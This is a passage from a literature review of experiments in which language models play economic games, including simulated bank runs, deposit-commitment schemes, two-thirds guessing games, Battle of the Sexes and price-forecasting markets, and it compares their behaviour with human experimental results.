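Fu and colleagues tested four of the models in both versions. The main bank failed in 19 of 20 runs and the easier one in 17 of 20. A steady reported probability of 10 per cent cannot explain the 17 failures, but a steady 15 per cent would produce both results. The failure rates alone therefore don't show that depositors panicked. The rise in reported probabilities is the evidence for panic, since an agent that reports 50 per cent is doing more than hedging.

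Both explanations probably apply together. The simulator's draws create withdrawals that no agent firmly chose, and the other agents then see these withdrawals as real. Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank runs as coordination failures*, found a similar effect among people. Runs were rare when participants knew how many depositors would have to withdraw, and frequent when this number was random.

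The debt game is better evidence of genuine caution, because occasional demands for repayment have less time to accumulate. Only four creditors make decisions before round 4. If each demanded repayment with a probability of 10 per cent whenever its loan was due, two or more would do so in only about 15 per cent of runs. The borrower failed before round 4 in 74 per cent of runs, which would require a probability of roughly one in three for each demand.

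In crowdfunding, the same format helps the agents coordinate. A backer that reports a 30 per cent chance of pledging in each of nine rounds has a 96 per cent chance of pledging at least once, and the pledge remains unless the backer later withdraws it. Fu and colleagues say the failure rate is lower because hesitation does not destroy a project's funding. But the pledges that accumulate over the rounds also make the project succeed, whereas accumulated withdrawals make the bank fail.

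A simple test would be to have each agent choose "withdraw" or "stay" outright. Fu and colleagues list this as a possible extension but did not run it. They varied the bank's finances, but the agents reported probabilities in every version.

### Three ways to lock in deposits

Fu and colleagues then let agents commit to leaving their money in place. In the bank game, the schemes work as follows:

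- **Paid retention.** The bank, also played by an LLM, offers depositors a bonus for staying until a set date. Those who accept cannot leave early. The bank pays the bonus only if it survives, but the promise counts as a debt in the meantime.
- **Unpaid agreement.** The bank asks depositors to sign without offering payment. A depositor that signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
- **Depositor coalition.** Depositors form a group themselves. Joining locks in a member's deposit, and leaving takes three rounds of notice. Members see the group's total and can vote to announce it to outsiders.

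All three reduced failures in every game:

| Scheme | Bank fails | Borrower fails | Project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid retention | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid agreement | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Coalitions work well in the bank game because they form early. Once depositors have locked in 6.52 units, everyone else can withdraw without causing the bank to fail. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in round 1 before anyone could withdraw, because agents decide whether to join before they report a probability. Over the whole game, depositors locked in an average of 11.9 units with coalitions, 10.2 with agreements and 8.9 with paid retention. The bank offered retention bonuses sparingly because they increased its debts.

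Fu and colleagues also argue that early commitments give other depositors confidence. One Claude depositor outside an agreement cited the amount already committed and reported only a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing. With coalitions, however, depositors outside the group reported about a 20 per cent chance on average. If all fifteen depositors had reported that chance, expected withdrawals would have passed the failure point in round 4. This suggests that the locks did more than confidence to save the banks, although the depositors who stayed outside may have been unusually cautious.

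The locks also remove the accumulation problem. When a member joins, the simulator sets its probability of withdrawing to zero, so one definite choice replaces up to twelve random draws. Part of the coalitions' success may therefore come from avoiding the probability format. If the models had chosen outright whether to withdraw, the schemes might have had less to correct.

In the main bank game, coalitions saved 26 of 35 banks and agreements saved 25, which is weak evidence that coalitions are better. The evidence is stronger in a harder version, tested with four models, in which the bank fails after losing only about 3.7 units. There, coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks, while agreements saved 6 and paid retention saved 10. The coalitions' longer notice period may have helped, since a depositor that signs an agreement can leave much sooner.

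Neither GPT model benefited much from coalitions in the main game. GPT-5.6 Sol's bank survived in one of five runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra's survived in none. Yet Terra's bank survived in three of five runs of the harder version, which shows how much results based on five runs can vary.

### Depositors who read each other's posts

Another simulation, in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), adds communication and several banks. It models the crisis of March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and then on First Republic. It includes these two banks and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors played by GPT-4.1 mini, and runs for 50 rounds. Each round, a depositor sees its bank's finances, an index of the bank's default risk, the last withdrawal rate and posts from its neighbours in a social network. It then chooses directly whether to withdraw everything,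 and can write a post.

In the main LLM run, SVB failed after depositors withdrew 30 per cent of deposits and First Republic after 40 per cent. The regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. Rajan and Ruaño report withdrawal rates of 81.3 per cent for uninsured depositors and 34.5 per cent for insured ones. They compare the result with the real crisis, in which SVB lost 24 per cent of its deposits on 9 March before regulators closed it, First Republic failed on 1 May, and safer regional banks survived.

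Much of this agreement was built into the model:

| Part of the model | How Rajan and Ruaño set it |
|---|---|
| Share of uninsured deposits | Official reports for SVB and First Republic; a typical value for the regional bank |
| Social network and links between banks | Estimated from Twitter activity during the crisis |
| Initial risk of default | 5%, 3% and 1%, chosen to give the intended order |
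| Later events | Scripted rise in SVB's risk and rescue funds for First Republic |
| Withdrawals that trigger closure | 25%, 35% and 40% of deposits; SVB's figure based on its real outflow |

The order of failure is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict a crisis, and the withdrawal totals reveal even less about the depositors. Each bank pays out at most 10 per cent of its initial deposits per round. The reported totals, 30 per cent for SVB and 40 per cent for First Republic, are the levels at which a run at full speed would pass the banks' limits of 25 and 35 per cent.

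The gap in withdrawal rates between insured and uninsured depositors is closer to a prediction, because nobody set the two rates directly. But the published prompt for uninsured depositors stresses that they will probably lose most or all of their money if the bank fails. It also says they are "more likely to withdraw" if many others withdrew or their neighbours are worried, so some of the contagion comes from the prompt itself.

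The two rates also do not match the bank totals. Given each bank's share of uninsured deposits, the rates imply that about two thirds of all depositors withdrew, but the three banks lost an average of 25 per cent. The rates may include requests that the banks did not pay. They also appear to come from a single LLM run, so they are too uncertain to use as estimates of what real depositors would do.

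Rajan and Ruaño compared the LLM's behaviour with a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one. As the fragile bank became riskier, the LLM moved towards the safer bank, as people did, and it did not often withdraw early unless the risk was high. Its choices varied less than people's. *Bank choice, bank runs, and coordination in the presence of two banks* (2023), a study of the same kind of choice, found that people coordinated on the higher-return bank at low and medium risk but not at high risk.

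The simulations are more informative about how links between banks combine. With 20 runs for each setting, First Republic failed in 20 per cent of runs when only shared depositors connected it to SVB, 5 per cent when only the social network was active, and 65 per cent with both. Adding spillovers, through which bad news about SVB raises fears about other banks, increased the failure rate to 85 per cent.

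Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives. But with the settings they calibrated, First Republic failed in 65 per cent of runs without any spillovers, which contradicts this claim.

Replacing the LLM with a simple formula gave the same overall pattern, with slightly fewer withdrawals. The results therefore seem to depend more on the network and the banks' rules than on anything particular to language models.

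### Why the one-shot fund saw fewer runs

Anand and colleagues describe LLM investors as less prone to runs than Q-learners. Where both a run and no run were equilibria, only some of the LLM investors redeemed. The incentive to run is not much stronger in the repeated bank than in the fund. The bank's reward for staying, 1.114, matches what the fund pays at a θ of about 0.56 if nobody redeems, and the LLM investors disagreed at values close to that. In the fund, such disagreement produces a partial redemption and the game ends, while in the bank the depositors who stayed see the damage and have to decide again.

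In experiments with people, Garratt and Keister found that participants were more likely to withdraw when they had several opportunities to do so than when they made a single decision. In an earlier version of the study, Garratt reported that experiencing a run also affected later withdrawals much more when participants had several opportunities. An LLM depositor has no memory of earlier games, but during a game its prompt shows its past decisions and the bank's losses.

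The action format also differs. Anand and colleagues asked for an outright choice with randomness set to the minimum, so an investor that leaned slightly towards staying would normally stay. In Fu and colleagues' bank, a depositor with the same leaning could have a 40 per cent chance of withdrawing every round. Rajan and Ruaño's depositors chose outright and still ran, so a run does not require the probability format, though the prompt and scripted events in that study pushed depositors towards withdrawing.

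The label of an action can change how likely a model is to choose it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) used repeated two-action games to measure the probability that a model gave to the best reply to its own belief about its opponent. This probability was often above 90 per cent when the best reply was called "A" and lower when it was called "B". A bias towards "A" is unlikely to explain why Anand and colleagues saw fewer redemptions with neutral wording, because redeeming was Action A in that prompt.

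The choice of model may matter as much as any of these factors. Anand and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-R1. Fu and colleagues tested seven models, and a newer DeepSeek model was the only one whose depositors never caused the bank to fail. With the other six, 27 of 30 banks failed. Different attitudes to risk may partly explain this. In a gambling task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Claude models were strongly risk-seeking, while a GPT model was more risk-averse than people. This fits the lack of bank failures with DeepSeek and the runs with GPT, but not the five bank failures with Claude or the refusal of DeepSeek creditors to extend loans.

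Nobody has yet run the same model in both games. Researchers could start with DeepSeek-R1 in the one-shot fund, then add more rounds, visible losses and reported probabilities, one at a time and in that order. They could identify the cause by seeing which addition raises redemptions.

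## Language models and people in guessing and coordination games

Depositors and investors in a run game have to guess what others will do. Economists have used games to study how people make such guesses since the 1990s, and researchers have recently given several of these games to language models. Models released by 2023 usually reasoned fewer steps ahead than people, while newer ones usually reason more steps ahead. There is much less evidence on games with several equilibria, where a player cannot work out what to do just by reasoning further ahead.

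### Two steps from 50

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Suppose a player expects the others to choose at random, so that they average about 50. Two thirds of 50 is 33.3, the best guess after one step of reasoning. If the others have all taken that step, the average will be 33.3 and the best guess is 22.2, which takes two steps. Further steps lead to 14.8, 9.9 and eventually 0, the equilibrium. (If only whole numbers are allowed, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium too.)

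A player's own guess counts towards the average, so in a group of 18 the exact best guess is about 0.65 times the average of the other 17, or 19.6 if they average 30 and 32.7 if they average 50. The best guess rises with the others' guesses, as a seller's best price rises with its rival's. But only the winner earns anything, so the incentive to guess higher does not grow smoothly.

A player may guess high because they have not thought far ahead, or because they have but expect that the others will not.

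### Older models guess high, newer ones low

Siting Estee Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, analysed 150 games among models released by 2023 and concluded that they reason less deeply than people. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that they reason more deeply than people. They asked each model for 50 guesses in each of 16 settings copied from experiments with people. The last column of the table shows how many times one must multiply 50 by two thirds to reach the average guess.

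| Player | Average guess | Steps from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 0.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Game theorists | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| PaLM | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 7.1 |

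All the older models guessed higher on average than the students, and all the newer ones guessed lower. But students guess higher than newspaper readers and game theorists do. GPT-4o guessed about as low as newspaper readers, and Claude Sonnet 4 about as low as game theorists.

The release date may not explain the whole gap, because no model appears in both studies and the prompts differed. Lu's models played against each other and chose from a range whose upper limit varied at random up to 1,000 (the table rescales their guesses to an upper limit of 100). The newer models chose from 0 to 100 and were told that their opponents were undergraduates.

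The number of steps also depends on where the reasoning starts. GPT-4's median guess was 44.4, which is less than one step from 50 but exactly two steps from 100. A player can reach 44.4 from 100 by first noticing that two thirds of the average never exceeds 66.7, so no higher guess makes sense. Once everyone knows this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. The same reasoning lowered the ceiling on prices in the first section. Lu's models took between 1 and 2.5 steps on average, counted from the top of the range.

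### A low guess is not always a good one

The newer models changed their guesses sharply when the prompt described different opponents. In a game with 24 players, Gemini's average guess was 0.4 against people who score well on a test of reflective thinking and 24.9 against people who score badly. Claude Sonnet 4's averages were 8.5 and 27.9. The number of reasoning steps is therefore not a fixed trait of the model, and a low guess partly reflects an expectation that the other players reason well. The prompt also described the model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so it may have been playing a role as well as predicting their guesses.

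Against real students, the models closest to equilibrium would do worst. If the other 17 players average 36.7, the best guess is about 24. GPT-4o's average guess of 22.0 is close to this, while Llama's 2.8 would rarely win. Models from 2026 may still have trouble predicting people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks from behavioural science, and the best won only 17 per cent of its guessing-game sessions. How poor this result is depends on the group size, since a player in a group of six would win about as often by luck.

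In the two-player version, players don't need to predict each other's guesses because the lower number always wins. If one player picks 20 and the other 30, two thirds of the average is 16.7, which is closer to 20. The best choice is therefore 0, whatever the opponent does. Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the five models they tested identified 0 as the best choice. Llama came closest, with an average guess of 0.9 against academic conference attendees, but it guessed 18.7 against first-year economics students. In the original experiment with people, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of conference attendees chose 0.

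Telling a model how deeply its opponent reasons separates reasoning from beliefs more cleanly. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does this with four models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Lower guesses without deeper reasoning

The older models, Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, guessed close to 0 by the last round when they played six rounds and saw the recent results. People's guesses fall in a similar way. Guesses can fall like this even if players don't reason more deeply as they go. If every player always takes a single step from the previous round's average, their guesses are 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9, 6.6 and 4.4. Lu found that the models' depth of reasoning, measured from the previous average, stayed between about 0 and 1.4 steps throughout.

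This fits the argument of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), which tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. Teo argues that a model's size fixes its depth of reasoning and that the model does not revise this depth during play. The evidence that models do not revise it comes from another game, in which players contribute to a common pot. People gradually contribute less over ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Raising the models' randomness made their choices as varied as people's in some cases. But people's choices vary because people reason to different depths, while randomness only scatters a model's answers around one depth.

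Which models play together also affects whether they learn. Ten copies of PaLM kept choosing about 50, but their guesses fell when the group included even one GPT-3.5 agent. A likely reason is that identical agents tie. If all ten choose 50, they share the prize and never see a lower guess win. One different player is enough to give them that evidence. The two UCB sellers in Bichler and colleagues' pricing experiment similarly got stuck at a high price.

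### What people expect of a language model

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game for money, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models and 38 per cent guessed higher. Four per cent chose 0 against people and 15 per cent did so against the models, which accounts for much of the difference in the averages.

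Of the eleven students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to the equilibrium or already knew the game. Another four expected the models to cooperate by all choosing 0 and sharing the prize. That expectation is odd because the prize is fixed, so players would split it equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was.

Both expectations were wrong, since ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2 each chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any guess below 50, including 0, wins against two opponents who choose 50. In a bank run, however, a wrong belief about the other players could be expensive.

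The students always played against people before playing against the models, so some of the drop may come from practice. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer significant, and the rise in zero choices is only weakly significant (p = 0.066).

People do not adjust to machines in every game. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. Participants barely changed their strategies when the opponents included language models, and they outperformed the models. Normann and Sternberg similarly found that telling sellers about a pricing algorithm had no significant effect on prices. The guessing game has an obvious "clever" answer that people can expect a machine to choose. Neither Blotto nor a run game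 with two equilibria has such an answer, so the result of Barak and Costa-Gomes may not carry over to run games.

### When the players prefer different equilibria

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. The payoffs below are those that Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used, with player 1's payoff first:

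| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Each player has more reason to choose football if the other does, so the game has strategic complementarities. Both "football together" and "ballet together" are equilibria, but neither payoff-dominates the other because each player does better in a different one. Neither is risk-dominant either. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose football or ballet, player 1 should choose football and player 2 should choose ballet, so they would fail to coordinate. People who play the game repeatedly often coordinate by taking turns.

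Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 in games of ten rounds. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, it chose its own preferred option every round and matched the program only half the time. It earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by following the pattern. Changing the labels, the payoffs or the story around the game did not help.

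GPT-4 could predict the pattern but did not act on its predictions. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's next move, it was correct from round 5, and from round 3 when it only watched two other players. When they asked it to predict the move before choosing its own, it began to take turns from round 5. The share of matching rounds rose from 50 to 80 per cent, which brought its score to 71 points. Two ordinary copies of GPT-4 matched in 60 per cent of rounds. Two copies that predicted first matched in every round, but they always chose player 1's favourite instead of taking turns.

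The prediction step also helped people. In a further experiment, 195 participants played GPT-4 without knowing whether they faced a person or a program. Those who played the version that made a prediction before choosing coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes and earned significantly more. They were also more likely to believe that they had played a person. No participants played each other, so the experiment does not show how well two people would have done in the same conditions.

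The weakness does not extend to all coordination games. In games where both players prefer the same outcome, GPT-4 earned 99 per cent of the maximum. In the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes, it earned 80 per cent. But that maximum assumes that a player gets its favourite outcome every time, so two people who took turns perfectly in the game above would earn only 85 per cent.

The models are also old. In the first version of the study, from 2023, they had to answer with a single token, in this case one letter, which left little room for reasoning. Newer models often reason before they answer and may predict the other player's move without a special prompt. The result is therefore better evidence of a gap between predicting and acting in 2023 models than of how current models coordinate.

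### Forecasting a price that depends on forecasts

Guessing games also resemble markets in which today's price depends on what traders expect it to be. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six forecasters predict a price in each of 50 rounds and earn more the closer they come. Apart from a little random noise, their average forecast f sets the price:

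- With positive feedback, the price is (20/21) × (f + 3). Higher forecasts raise it, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to go up.
- With negative feedback, the price is (20/21) × (123 − f). Higher forecasts lower it, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more.

In both markets, 60 is the only forecast that proves correct if everybody makes it. When others raise their forecasts, the best forecast rises under positive feedback (strategic complementarity) and falls under negative feedback.

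Suppose all six forecast 70. With positive feedback, the price is 69.5. Everyone is off by only half a unit and earns 1,294 of a possible 1,300 points, so they have almost no reason to change their forecasts. With negative feedback, the price is 50.5 and everyone earns nothing. If they then forecast halfway between their last forecast and the last price, their new forecast is 60.2, which is almost at the equilibrium. With positive feedback, the same rule moves their forecast only from 70 to 69.8. So even when there is only one equilibrium, players may not reach it quickly if their errors reinforce each other.

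Both people and language models behaved differently in the two markets:

| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Near 60 within about 10 rounds | Large swings, or a price slightly above 60 |
| GPT-4 | Near 60 in 10 to 15 rounds | Quickly steady, slightly above 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | Near 60 after about 25 rounds | Large, slow swings |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how strongly each forecaster extrapolates recent price changes. With positive feedback, people expected about two thirds of the last change to continue. GPT-4 extrapolated by a similar amount, and GPT-3.5 by more. With negative feedback, extrapolation was close to zero for people and both models. The models' strategies varied less than people's. For example, some people took the last price as their starting point under positive feedback, but no clear group of models did.

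The resemblance to human markets depends on the set-up. All the agents saw the full price history, but their prompts included only a few of their own earlier answers and reasoning. GPT-4's prices settled when the prompt included three or five of these, but did not settle in either market when it included only one. Fish and colleagues also found that GPT-4 priced worse as a monopolist without its notes. Part of the similarity in the table comes from using the settings that best matched the human markets. The difference in how the models followed trends appeared across nearly all the settings.

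In one bubble, GPT-3.5's written reasoning did not predict the turning point. The price stopped rising when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though that agent had just written that it expected the price to rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to the high randomness setting. The other agents then gradually followed the price down, so a small random change could end a trend that all the agents expected to continue.

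### Human thresholds in speculative attacks

The best-known human benchmark for games with two equilibria is a laboratory version of a currency crisis. Traders decide whether to attack a currency, and an attack pays off only if enough traders join. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared sessions in which everyone knew the state of the economy with sessions in which each participant saw only a private signal of it.

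Participants mostly used threshold strategies, both when everyone knew the state and when they had private signals. When everyone knew the state, their thresholds departed from the global-game solution towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so they took the risky action more often than the theory predicts. With private signals, their thresholds were closer to the theory. The two conditions differed only a little, and the point at which participants coordinated was about equally predictable in both. Changes in the payoffs shifted the thresholds in the predicted direction.

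In Anand and colleagues' mutual fund game, the risky action is to stay, so the same boldness would prevent runs. If people behaved there as they did in the laboratory, they would switch from redeeming to staying between the payoff-dominant cutoff of 0.5 and the global-game cutoff of 0.572. The Q-learners switched between 0.55 and 0.575, so people might redeem somewhat less than the Q-learners did. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has tested that game with people.

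People differ more clearly from the language models, which followed the global-game cutoff closely when they had private signals but disagreed when all of them knew θ. For people, the same change in information made little difference, perhaps because participants in such experiments usually play many rounds and see the outcomes, which the LLM investors could not do.

People may not follow global-game reasoning at all. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) used games with unequal players. In these games, the global-game solution differs from the best reply to the Laplacian belief that every number of risk-takers is equally likely, whereas in the fund the two are the same. The best reply to the Laplacian belief predicted individual choices better than the global-game solution did. Researchers could use the same games to test whether a language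 model chooses the global-game solution or, like people, something closer to the best reply to the Laplacian belief.

### People, Q-learners and language models in one run game

No study appears to have tested people, Q-learners and language models in the same run game. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. They cover bargaining, cooperation, coordination and auctions, but not bank runs or speculative attacks.

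Anand and colleagues come closest to comparing Q-learners, language models and people directly, but they tested no people, and results from different games are hard to compare. The speculative-attack game of Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels would be a good first game for this comparison because human results already exist for both public and private information. Q-learners could play it with the same payoffs. Language models could receive the participants' instructions and see the results of each round, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for price forecasts.
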